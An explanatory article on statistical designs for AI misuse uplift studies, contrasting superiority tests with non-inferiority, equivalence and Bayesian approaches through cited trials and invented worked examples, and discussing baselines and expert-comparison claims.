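# Equivalence and non-inferiority designs for showing that an AI model gives no meaningful misuse uplift

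## What uplift studies measure, and why "no significant difference" does not mean "no uplift"

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task, compared with a stated baseline, usually the ordinary internet. This difference is called uplift. AI developers, governments and independent researchers run such studies partly to judge whether a model would help someone cause harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed dealt at least in part with worst-case misuse, and the median study had 110 participants.

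Developers and regulators often want a misuse study to support the conclusion that a model gives no meaningful uplift, but most uplift studies use a statistical design that cannot support it by itself. Medical researchers faced the same problem decades ago and addressed it partly with equivalence and non-inferiority designs, in which the researcher starts by assuming that a meaningful difference exists and must gather enough evidence to reject that assumption.

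### The parts of an uplift study

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large laboratory trial from the summer of 2025 that followed the usual design of an uplift study. It was run for Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a working laboratory, without instruction. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm, which could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to the internet-only arm. Because assignment was random, the groups should differ only by chance, apart from their access to the models. If the AI arm then does better by more than chance would explain, the models are the likely cause.

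The study includes an internet-only arm because a novice can already learn a good deal with a search engine, and what matters for misuse is how much the model adds. To keep that arm free of AI, the organisers used firewalls to block AI tools, including the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and cut off email and messaging. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them. Even so, four of the 76 later said they had occasionally used AI tools to help them study. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected more cheating in uplift studies than in drug trials, where a patient without the drug usually has no way to get it.

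Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set a proxy task, which is an acceptable task that calls for similar skills. Hong and colleagues used five laboratory tasks that together represent part of the work of producing a virus. A proxy always covers less than the danger it represents. An expert in the interviews warned that finding no uplift on one route to misuse does not rule out uplift on routes nobody studied.

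The remaining part is the outcome, which researchers should choose before they see any data. Hong and colleagues preregistered theirs, the share of each arm that completed the three core tasks. The staff who scored the samples did not know which arm had produced them, though the participants knew whether they had a chatbot. When the outcome is success or failure, the base rate is the share of the baseline group that succeeds. The risk difference is the AI arm's success rate minus the base rate, and the risk ratio is the AI arm's success rate divided by the base rate. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ratio of this kind as the main measure of harmful uplift, where 1 means no uplift and 5 means that people do five times as well with the model. Other studies grade answers on a scale and compare average scores.

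### What a superiority test can show

Hong and colleagues describe their study as a superiority trial, and most uplift studies follow the same logic, whether or not they use the label. The analyst tests the data against a null hypothesis, which in a superiority trial is that the model adds nothing. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of getting a result at least as far from it as the one observed. By convention, analysts call a p-value below 0.05 "significant" and reject the null hypothesis.

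In a superiority test, a type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which means concluding that there is uplift when there is none. A type II error is failing to reject a false null hypothesis, which means missing real uplift. The 0.05 threshold limits the risk of a type I error to 5% but does not limit the risk of a type II error. Power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and it increases with the number of participants and the size of the effect.

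A confidence interval is a range of effect sizes that the data do not contradict. The method that produces a 95% interval captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. When the interval for a risk ratio lies wholly above 1, the superiority test shows a statistically significant increase. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with the internet alone, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

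As Halsey (2025) notes in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a conventional p-value can provide evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it. A large p-value means the data are compatible with zero uplift, but the same data may be just as compatible with a lot of uplift.

### An invented trial of 40 people per arm

Suppose a trial has 40 people in each arm, and two people in the internet-only arm and three in the AI arm complete the proxy task. The base rate is 5% and the AI arm's rate is 7.5%, so the risk difference is 2.5 percentage points and the risk ratio is 1.5.

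Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a one-sided p-value (one that counts only results in the model's favour) of 0.5 here. Five people succeeded in all. If the model adds nothing, each of them was equally likely to be in either arm, so three or more would be in the AI arm exactly half the time. The p-value is ten times the usual threshold of 0.05, so the developer can truthfully report no significant difference.

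Now the confidence interval. The usual approximation works with the logarithm of the risk ratio, whose standard error (a measure of how much chance moves an estimate) is

√(1/3 − 1/40 + 1/2 − 1/40) = 0.885.

The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so the 95% interval for the logarithm is 0.405 ± 1.96 × 0.885, or −1.33 to 2.14. Converting back to ratios gives 0.26 to 8.5. Other methods shift the ends somewhat, but none gives a narrow interval with only five successes. The trial's results are consistent with a model that cuts a novice's chances to about a quarter and with one that multiplies them by eight.

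The p-value depends on the size of the trial as well as the size of the uplift. With two successes in the internet-only arm, the AI arm would have needed eight, or four times as many, for the superiority test to come out significant (p = 0.044). Seven would have given a p-value of 0.077. But if the trial had been a hundred times larger, with 300 successes out of 4,000 in the AI arm and 200 out of 4,000 in the internet-only arm, the original ratio of 1.5 would have given a p-value of about two in a million.

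Suppose next that the model really does triple the success rate, from 5% to 15%. The chance that a one-sided Fisher test at the 5% level picks this up depends on how the researchers run the trial:

| Invented trial, true success rates 5% without the model and 15% with it | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 40 people per arm, everyone in the AI arm uses the model | 28% |
| 40 people per arm, half of the AI arm never uses it | 9% |
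| 10 people per arm, everyone in the AI arm uses the model | 3% |

The best of these three trials would miss a threefold uplift more often than not, and the other two would miss it nearly every time. Each miss would be reported as "no significant difference" between the groups.

### Who pays for each error

A superiority test limits the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%, but it doesn't limit the risk of false reassurance, which means concluding that there is no meaningful uplift when there is. That risk depends on the sample size and how careful the researchers are. A false alarm mostly harms the developer, who may delay a release or build unnecessary safeguards, and users, who lose a useful tool, while false reassurance harms the public.

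Most of science sensibly puts the burden of proof on the researcher who claims a discovery, and a sloppy experiment hurts that researcher by making the effect harder to find. In a safety study, a sloppy experiment can help the developer, because a non-significant result lets the developer proceed. Anything that blurs the comparison makes that result more likely, including too few participants, tasks so hard that nobody finishes, participants who never learn to use the model, and AI use in the internet-only arm. This can happen without the developer intending it.

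Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that uplift research should reverse the usual priorities and treat a false alarm as less serious than overlooking a model that pushes a malicious person past a catastrophic threshold. They ask for at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would raise a safety concern, and for a formal equivalence test whenever the result is not significant.

In the Neyman–Pearson framework, as *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* describes it, researchers may act as if the null hypothesis were true after a non-significant result, provided they specified the alternative and gave the study enough power. So if a trial really had a 95% chance of detecting the uplift that matters, a non-significant result would be reassuring. But researchers calculate power beforehand from a guess at the base rate, which can be badly wrong. Hong and colleagues planned for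 far more successes than they got, and they say their trial was underpowered as a result. Once the data are in, the confidence interval is a better guide than planned power to what the trial has ruled out.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a 157-person trial run for the UK AI Security Institute. Under the heading of limited evidence of uplift, it reports that the estimates for completing a whole attack were generally not significant, though the estimate for novices on the easiest attack was a gain of 18 percentage points. "Limited evidence of uplift" is a fair description of such results, but a hurried reader can easily mistake it for "evidence of limited uplift", which is a different claim.

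Readers change their minds after null results, sometimes for good reasons. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed forecasters before and after they learned that the Active Site trial had found no significant difference. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI arm to finish the core tasks, but about 5% did, and this low success rate made some downward revision reasonable. The lack of significance alone would not have, since a trial of ten people would probably also have found no significant difference.

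### Absence of evidence, and proof of safety

Medical statisticians have argued for half a century that a non-significant result does not show that a treatment has no effect. *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size* (Freiman, Chalmers and colleagues, 1978) re-examined 71 "negative" randomised trials and found that 50 had more than a 10% risk of missing a treatment that improved the response by half.

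*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) illustrates the point with a trial of two treatments for bleeding from enlarged veins. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. With that sample, they had a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about existed, which is about the same as the chance if the treatments did not differ at all. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

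Altman and Bland also give an example of the harm this mistake can do. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had reached significance, but the pooled results of all 24 showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors had been slow to see the drugs' value because most of the individual trials looked negative. Altman and Bland also doubted whether a lack of evidence is a good enough reason to do nothing on questions of public health. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, still rank the mistake among the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

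Toxicologists call a test a proof of hazard when the investigator assumes a substance is harmless and looks for evidence against that assumption, and a proof of safety when the investigator assumes it is harmful and must produce evidence that it is not. Hothorn (2014), in *Statistical evaluation of toxicological bioassays*, says that standard toxicity tests are meant to prove harmlessness, but toxicologists almost always use the proof of hazard, which he calls inadequate. *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects*, a review of field trials of genetically modified crops, says the main advantage of a proof of safety is that people who want to show a crop is safe have to run large, well-replicated experiments.

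The European Food Safety Authority's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* has field studies start from the assumption that a pesticide harms bees. The agency's reason is that a pesticide reaches the field-study stage only when simpler tests have failed to exclude a risk. Uplift trials of AI models are now in much the same position. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, wrote in a 2026 post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that companies used to be able to point to biology benchmarks on which models did worse than experts. Models now beat the experts on most of those benchmarks, so this simpler test no longer excludes the risk.

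If the test starts by assuming the model is harmful, the hypothetical trial of 40 people per arm would be too small to show that a harmless model is harmless. The developer would have to pay for a larger study or not make the claim.

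## How to reverse the null hypothesis: upper bounds and two one-sided tests

To reverse the burden of proof, the analyst runs an ordinary t-test, the standard test for comparing two averages, but compares the observed uplift with the margin instead of with zero. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* traces the idea to Hodges and Lehmann, two statisticians who suggested in 1954 that researchers test whether two averages differ by more than the smallest difference of practical interest. A study can show that a difference is smaller than a stated amount, but it can't show that the difference is exactly zero, because some chance variation always remains.

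### Three pairs of hypotheses

Let U be the true uplift, here the AI arm's average score minus the internet-only arm's. Let Δ be the margin, the smallest uplift that would count as meaningful. The researchers justify and fix Δ before they see any data. Each test has a null hypothesis, H0, and an alternative, H1, which the analyst accepts only after rejecting H0.

| Test | H0 | H1 | What rejecting H0 supports |
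|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | U ≤ 0 | U > 0 | The model helps |
| Non-inferiority | U ≥ Δ | U < Δ | Any uplift is smaller than the margin |
| Equivalence | U ≤ −Δ or U ≥ Δ | −Δ < U < Δ | Any effect, helpful or unhelpful, is smaller than the margin |

Researchers who measure uplift as a ratio, as Vaccaro and colleagues do, can use the same three tests on the logarithm of the ratio, comparing it with the logarithm of the margin. A ratio of 1 has a logarithm of 0, so zero still means no uplift.

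A trial that fails to reject the reversed null hypothesis, U ≥ Δ, doesn't show that the model gives meaningful uplift, just as failing to reject the usual null hypothesis doesn't show that uplift is zero. The true uplift may still be below Δ, and a larger trial might show that.

### The misleading name "non-inferior"

Medical researchers usually run a non-inferiority trial to show that a cheaper or easier treatment works nearly as well as the standard one. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in Sequential, Multiple Assignment, Randomized Trials (SMARTs)* (Ghosh, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2017) describes a weight-loss programme that starts people on a phone app and adds coaching only for those who respond poorly. Coaching is expensive, so the designers hope this programme is non-inferior to one that coaches everybody. Higher scores are better in that trial, and the concern is that the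 cheaper programme will score too low.

In a misuse study, a higher score means better performance on the proxy task, so a higher score in the AI arm is worse for the public. A model is "non-inferior" if it is not much more helpful to an attacker than the internet alone.

To show that a model gives no meaningful misuse uplift, the whole confidence interval for the difference must lie below +Δ. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives engineering students the ordinary non-inferiority rule, which requires the whole interval to lie above −Δ. Applying that rule to misuse could clear a very dangerous model. If the margin is 10 points and a model raises novices' scores by 40, the interval would lie far above −10, and the model would pass.

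Authors also use different names for the test against an upper limit alone. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls it a test for inferiority, *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* calls it a one-sided equivalence test, and toxicologists would recognise it as a proof of safety. Checking the hypotheses stated in a study is safer than relying on the label.

### Two one-sided tests, step by step

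The standard equivalence procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), comes from research on generic drugs. Patients can be harmed by absorbing too much or too little of a generic, so regulators care about differences in both directions. Schuirmann, then a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), set out the method in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987).

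In an invented uplift trial, graders mark each participant's work out of 100. The 50 people in the internet-only arm average 40 points and the 50 in the AI arm average 43. The standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) is 20 in both arms. The researchers set the margin at 10 points in advance.

The observed uplift, d, is 3 points. Its standard error is

SE = 20 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 4.

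The analyst splits the equivalence null hypothesis into two parts, U ≤ −10 and U ≥ 10, and calculates a t-statistic for each. A t-statistic is the distance between the estimate and the hypothesised value, measured in standard errors:

t(lower) = (d + Δ) / SE = (3 + 10) / 4 = 3.25

t(upper) = (d − Δ) / SE = (3 − 10) / 4 = −1.75

The lower test gives a p-value of 0.0008, the probability of seeing an uplift of 3 points or more if the true uplift were −10. The upper test gives 0.042, the probability of seeing 3 or less if the true uplift were 10. The analyst needs to reject both parts of the null hypothesis, so the larger p-value determines the result. Because 0.042 is below 0.05, the analyst concludes that the true uplift lies between −10 and 10 points. The superiority test on the same data has a t-statistic of 3/4 = 0.75 and a one-sided p-value of 0.23.

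When the arms differ in size or in the variance of their scores, Lakens recommends Welch's t-test, which calculates the standard error from each arm's own standard deviation.

Running both tests at the 5% level keeps the risk of falsely claiming equivalence at 5% or less, not 10%. The true uplift cannot be both below −10 and above 10, so at most one of the tests can reject wrongly. If the true uplift is 10, a false claim of equivalence requires the upper test to reject, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the lower test to reject as well cannot make false claims more common.

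The analyst can reach the same verdict from a confidence interval. With 100 participants, the upper test rejects at the 5% level when (d − Δ)/SE is −1.66 or lower. Rearranging gives

d + 1.66 × SE ≤ Δ.

The left-hand side is the top of a 90% confidence interval. Likewise, the lower test rejects when the bottom of that interval is above −Δ. So TOST at a significance threshold of α = 0.05 passes exactly when the whole 90% interval lies between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at one end. In the invented trial, the interval is 3 ± 6.6, or −3.6 to 9.6. The FDA applies the same rule to generic drugs, requiring the 90% interval for the ratio of the generic's absorption to the original drug's to fall between 80% and 125%.

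Krishnamachari recommends a 95% interval, which is equivalent to running each test at 2.5%. In the invented trial, that interval runs from −4.9 to 10.9, so the claim fails. Researchers therefore need to fix both α and the margin in advance, or they can choose whichever threshold gives the answer they want.

### Why planned power is a poor substitute

Before TOST, drug companies commonly used what Schuirmann calls the power approach. They declared two products equivalent if a test of no difference was non-significant and the estimated power to detect an important difference was at least 80%. This is close to the argument that a non-significant uplift trial is reassuring if it was large enough.

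Schuirmann gives an example in which a difference of up to 20 units counts as equivalent and the observed difference is 10. The power approach declares the products equivalent if the standard error is 6 but not if it is 2, because the 10-unit difference is then significantly different from zero. TOST does the reverse, declaring equivalence only in the more precise study.

With the power approach, the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence can also exceed the 5% that many users assumed. Schuirmann calculated that it could reach 6% in a small study with 10 degrees of freedom (a measure of sample size) and 12% in one with 100, and that it approaches 20% as studies grow. With TOST, the risk never exceeds the chosen α.

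Schuirmann also criticised Hauck and Anderson's rival method, in which the p-value is the difference between the two one-sided p-values. A study with one-sided p-values of 0.44 and 0.40 would provide almost no evidence against either part of the null hypothesis, but it would pass under this method with p = 0.04. He argued that an inadequate study should have no chance of establishing equivalence.

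### The one-sided test and the upper bound

The non-inferiority test uses only the upper of the two one-sided tests (TOST). In the invented trial, the t-statistic is −1.75 and the p-value is 0.042, so the analyst rejects the null hypothesis U ≥ 10 and the trial supports the claim of no meaningful uplift.

The matching interval has only one end. The one-sided 95% upper bound is

d + 1.66 × SE = 3 + 6.6 = 9.6 points,

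the same number as the top of the 90% interval, and the test passes because 9.6 is below 10. Publishing the upper bound is more useful than publishing the verdict alone, because readers can apply their own margin. A regulator who thinks that 8 points would be dangerous can see that this trial doesn't rule it out.

AI researchers have already reported a null result this way, on a question unrelated to misuse. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether eight language models could tell when someone had altered their internal computations. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, they scored 50.07% over 11,216 paired trials. Ferrara then used an equivalence test to show that any advantage over guessing was below 0.15 percentage points, rather than reporting only that there was no significant difference.

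### Which design fits misuse

A model that makes attackers less successful adds no misuse risk, so a safety claim only requires showing that U is below Δ, not that it is above −Δ. The one-sided test also needs fewer people. With a margin of half a standard deviation (the same as in the invented trial), 90% power and a true effect of zero, *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives a sample size of 88 people per group for the equivalence test and 70 for the one-sided test.

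Lakens makes a similar point about a replication of a study that found exposure to organic food made people harsher moral judges. He ran both tests but noted that one would have been enough, because the original claim was about an effect in one direction.

The one-sided test protects the public just as well as the equivalence test that Vaccaro and colleagues call for, because both limit the risk of false reassurance to α.

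The lower side is still worth checking. Suppose the AI arm in the invented trial had averaged 28 points instead of 43, 12 points below the internet-only arm. The 90% interval would run from −18.6 to −5.4, and the trial would pass the non-inferiority test far more easily. But people in the AI arm could also use the internet and were free to ignore the model, so a loss this large needs an explanation. The scorers may have mixed up the arms, or the more able participants may have dropped out of the AI arm. The model may also have given confident wrong answers that novices believed. In that case, an attacker who checked the answers, or used a better version of the model, might do much better than these participants.

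The two designs also behave differently in small trials. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 and the margin is 10, TOST cannot pass with 22 or fewer people per arm, even if the two arms have identical averages, because the 90% interval is wider than the range from −10 to 10. The one-sided test has no such minimum size, and with ten people per arm it passes if the AI arm happens to score about six points lower than the other arm. The risk of false reassurance is still at most 5%, but the pass would depend on an odd result.

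Researchers can sensibly rest the claim on the one-sided test and preregister a lower limit as a check. If the 90% interval falls entirely below zero, they investigate before anyone makes a safety claim. Because this check can only block a claim, it cannot raise the risk of false reassurance.

### Four possible results

The non-inferiority test is worth running whatever the superiority test finds. The tutorial *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* argues that psychologists need to test for both the presence and the absence of an effect, and the same is true of uplift. The two tests together have four possible results. The trials below are all invented, with a standard deviation of 20, a margin of 10 points and both tests at the one-sided 5% level.

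| Observed uplift and trial size | 90% interval | Superiority test | Non-inferiority test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points, 50 per arm | −3.6 to 9.6 | Not significant | Passes | No meaningful uplift |
| 3 points, 400 per arm | 0.7 to 5.3 | Significant | Passes | Real but below the margin |
| 12 points, 50 per arm | 5.4 to 18.6 | Significant | Fails | Real and possibly meaningful |
| 3 points, 15 per arm | −9.4 to 15.4 | Not significant | Fails | Inconclusive |

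Three of these trials found the same uplift of 3 points, and their conclusions differ only because the trials differ in size. An analyst who ran only the superiority test would report "no significant difference" for both the trial with 15 people per arm and the one with 50, although the smaller trial cannot rule out an uplift of 15 points.

"Real but below the margin" is the result most likely to confuse people. A newspaper could accurately report that the model significantly improved novices' scores, while the developer could accurately report that it gave no meaningful uplift. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* says researchers can then claim that there is an effect and that it is too small to be of interest, given their justification for the equivalence range. The developer's claim therefore depends on whether the margin is justified. If 3 points on this scale turned out to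 matter, the trial would be evidence of danger.

A trial can pass the superiority test and fail the non-inferiority test without showing that uplift is meaningful. In the trial with an observed uplift of 12 points, the true uplift could be as low as 5. To show meaningful uplift, the researchers would need a minimum-effect test, whose null hypothesis is U ≤ Δ. A trial passes this test when the bottom of its interval is above the margin. An observed uplift of 18 points, with an interval from 11.4 to 24.6, would have passed. When the true uplift is close to the margin, it takes a very large trial to show that it is above or below. When the true uplift equals the margin, either conclusion would be wrong.

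### Claims that cover several tasks

Uplift studies often set several tasks, and a developer will want to claim that the model gives no meaningful uplift on any of them. The null hypothesis is then that uplift U reaches the margin Δ on at least one task. To reject it, the analyst must reject U ≥ Δ separately for every task.

If a developer claims no meaningful uplift only when the tests on all five tasks pass, each test can keep its 5% threshold. Researchers who run many tests usually have to lower the threshold for each, because every extra test is another chance of a false positive. But suppose the model does give meaningful uplift on the third task. The developer can make the false claim only if the test for that task wrongly passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other tests there are. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test, and TOST is an example with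 two tests that must both pass.

The exemption covers only the claim about all the tasks together. Suppose uplift equals the margin on all five tasks and the results are independent. Each test then has a 5% chance of wrongly passing, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. A developer who announced whichever tasks passed would need a stricter threshold for each test.

Corrections for multiple comparisons have opposite effects in the two designs. In a superiority trial, a Bonferroni correction for five tasks lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, which makes uplift harder to detect and a reassuring result more likely. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks, and they ask researchers to publish both corrected and uncorrected p-values. In a non-inferiority trial, a stricter threshold makes the safety claim harder to support.

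Requiring every test to pass reduces power. If a harmless model has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing them all. Raising that overall chance to 90% requires about 98% power on each test, which takes roughly 1.6 times as many participants. The loss of power is smaller if people who do well on one task tend to do well on the others, as they often would when the same participants attempt all five.

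The cost gives developers a reason to test fewer tasks, or to average all the tasks into one score. But an average supports a weaker claim, because it can hide a dangerous task. If a model adds 30 points on one of five tasks and nothing on the others, its average uplift is 6 points, which is below a margin of 10.

### The Bayesian version

The p-value of 0.042 in the invented trial is the probability of data at least this reassuring if uplift were exactly at the margin. Most readers instead want the probability that uplift exceeds the margin, which a Bayesian analysis calculates. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about U before the trial, and combines it with the data to get a posterior distribution. A low enough posterior probability that U exceeds Δ, say below 5%, supports the safety claim.

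*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes a closely related method, the region of practical equivalence, in which the analyst checks whether the most credible values of the effect all lie inside a preset range. With a flat prior, which treats all values of U as equally plausible, and the same 90% interval, this method and TOST always reach the same conclusion. The posterior probability in the invented trial under a flat prior is 4.0%, almost the same as the p-value.

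Other priors can change the answer completely. The table uses two invented priors, both bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 5 points. The sceptic's prior is centred on no uplift, and the pessimist's is centred on 15 points. Each trial has an observed uplift of 3 points and a margin of 10 points, and the calculation treats the standard error as known.

| Prior | Probability that uplift exceeds 10 points, before the trial | After 15 people per arm | After 50 per arm | After 400 per arm |
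|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Undefined | 17% | 4.0% | Below 0.001% |
| Sceptic | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.4% | Below 0.001% |
| Pessimist | 84% | 61% | 23% | Below 0.001% |

The sceptic's probability is below 5% before the trial starts, so a developer who adopted that prior could pass without running one. With 15 people per arm, the prior counts for about twice as much as the data, and the sceptic and the pessimist still disagree almost completely. At 50 per arm they would still reach opposite decisions, and they agree only with the largest trial.

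Bayesian methods can still be useful despite this sensitivity. If earlier trials of similar models found little uplift, a prior lets researchers use that evidence, which would help when recruiting participants is slow and expensive. But a prior can be badly wrong, as the forecasts for the Active Site trial were. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* advises checking whether the conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the prior. For a safety claim, the natural check is to use a prior under which meaningful uplift is likely. Like the reversed null hypothesis, this prior presumes harm unless the data show otherwise.

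Analysts must also decide how low the posterior probability should be. In *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, Lindley (1998) argues that declaring two drugs equivalent is a decision, not purely an inference, so the analysis should weigh the losses from each mistake. In the simple trial he examines, this method gives seriously different results from the usual significance tests.

Applied to misuse, the simplest form of Lindley's approach compares the harm of false reassurance with the harm of restricting a harmless model. If false reassurance is 19 times as harmful, the developer should claim no meaningful uplift only when the probability of meaningful uplift is below 1 in 20, the familiar 5%. If it is 999 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1 in 1,000, and the 4% posterior probability from the invented trial with a flat prior would be far too high.

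## Choosing the comparison group, the outcome and the scale

To interpret an uplift figure, readers need to know what the model was compared with, what outcome was measured, and whether the figure is a difference or a ratio. Drug researchers face the same choices. *Equivalence and non inferiority trials* (D’Agostino, 2011) lists the choice of comparator and the choice between differences and ratios among the serious problems with non-inferiority trials. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), many AI capability thresholds refer to increases in human ability without specifying whether the humans in the comparison already have AI.

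### Four baselines

Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control condition, which is what a study's comparison arm has, from the baseline, which is the reference point for interpreting the result. For example, a company may want to compare its model with the tools people had in 2021, but it has to run its study with today's internet.

| Baseline | Claim it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
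| The internet without AI | The model adds little to what a novice can do with a search engine | An internet without AI is increasingly artificial |
| The internet plus older AI models | The model adds little to what people can already use | Ignores whatever the older models add |
| The tools of a fixed past year | The model adds little to the tools of that year | Nobody can recreate a past internet exactly |
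| Human experts | Novices with the model are still far below experts | Ignores how much the model contributed |

A developer deciding whether to release a model may prefer to compare it with the AI models people can already use, because withholding a model that adds little to those would protect almost nobody. This argument depends on the older models staying available and on someone having measured how much they help with misuse. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* similarly argues that comparing two new therapies that both lack good evidence typically does little to advance knowledge.

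Companies have also used the tools of a past year as a baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 measures success against what people could achieve with 2023 tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a 2021 baseline for biological and chemical threats. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes that threshold and one for AI research with a 2024 baseline. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so a chatbot could be part of the 2023 baseline but not the 2021 one. The same model could therefore show more uplift by OpenAI's definition than by Anthropic's.

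In its own trial, Anthropic gave the control group only basic internet resources, which is probably less help than a determined person could have had in 2023. This errs on the side of caution, because a weaker control group makes uplift look larger.

### The expert-shortfall test

The claim that novices with a model are still far below experts needs its own test. Let S be the shortfall, the experts' average score minus the AI arm's average score. The margin Δ is now the smallest gap that would count as "far below", so it needs a different justification from the margin for uplift. The hypotheses are

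H0: S ≤ Δ (novices with the model come within Δ of experts)

H1: S > Δ (novices with the model fall short by more than Δ).

The null hypothesis of this test is also that the model is dangerous. The calculation is the same as for the minimum-effect test in the previous section, except that the experts replace the AI arm and the AI arm replaces the internet-only arm.

Take the invented trial in which 50 people in the AI arm averaged 43 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 20. Suppose 25 experts attempt the same tasks and average 75, with the same standard deviation, and the researchers have set Δ at 20 points. The observed shortfall is 32 points and its standard error is

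SE = 20 × √(1/50 + 1/25) = 4.9.

The t-statistic is (32 − 20)/4.9 = 2.45, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.008. The lower bound of the one-sided 95% confidence interval is 23.8 points, which is above 20, so the trial supports the claim that novices with the model are far below experts. With only eight experts, the lower bound would be 19.3 and the trial would not support the claim.

The comparison between experts and novices using the model isn't randomised, because researchers can't assign people to be experts. That is acceptable here because the claim is about the size of the gap between the groups, not its cause. But researchers can easily widen the gap by accident, which makes the test easier to pass. This happens if the model refuses to answer or the novices don't know how to use it. Giving the experts less time or worse tools narrows the gap and makes the test harder to pass.

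### Why the two claims can come apart

The claim that a model "adds little to the internet" compares novices who use the model with novices who have only the internet. The claim that it leaves novices "far below experts" compares novices who use the model with experts, so either claim can be true without the other. For the invented averages below, an uplift under 10 points counts as little and a gap over 20 points counts as far.

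| Invented task | Internet-only novices | Novices with the model | Experts | Adds little to the internet? | Far below experts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 43 | 75 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 68 | 71 | 75 | Yes | No |
| C | 10 | 40 | 75 | No | Yes |
| D | 30 | 72 | 75 | No | No |

On task B, the internet has already brought novices close to experts. The model did not cause this, but a government worried about the total danger would not be reassured. On task C, the model has quadrupled novices' scores, yet a developer could truthfully announce that novices are still far below experts. If the next model raises their scores by the same number of points, novices will nearly match experts.

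A large Amazon study found something resembling task B. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 people with little technical training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without a pre-release model. Specialists rated the instruction in the model-assisted plans expert-level or better in 19% of biological cases and 69% of chemical ones, and all four domains exceeded the study's 10% threshold. But the study confirmed material uplift over public tools only in the radiological domain.

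The result for the other three domains is weaker evidence than it seems. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and reach 10% of the scale's range, and it had to meet both criteria in two separate comparisons. An improvement's failure to meet this standard doesn't show that uplift was small. The experts also rated the quality of the instruction, not what a novice could do with it.

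### Novices with AI on computer-based biology tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared novices with both baselines. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, ranging from multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting to programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science or engineering background did the written and multiple-choice sets, alternating between AI access and internet access only. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked under one of these two conditions, typically on a single task. Participants in the AI condition could use several leading models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4 added partway through.

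The study's main result, a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, is an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. An odds ratio is larger than the corresponding risk ratio whenever the model helps. Here accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so the risk ratio is about 3.5. Even at the bottom of the interval, a 5% success rate would rise to about 12%.

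Novices with AI did better than controls on seven of the eight question sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, they scored 27.7% and controls scored 5.1%.

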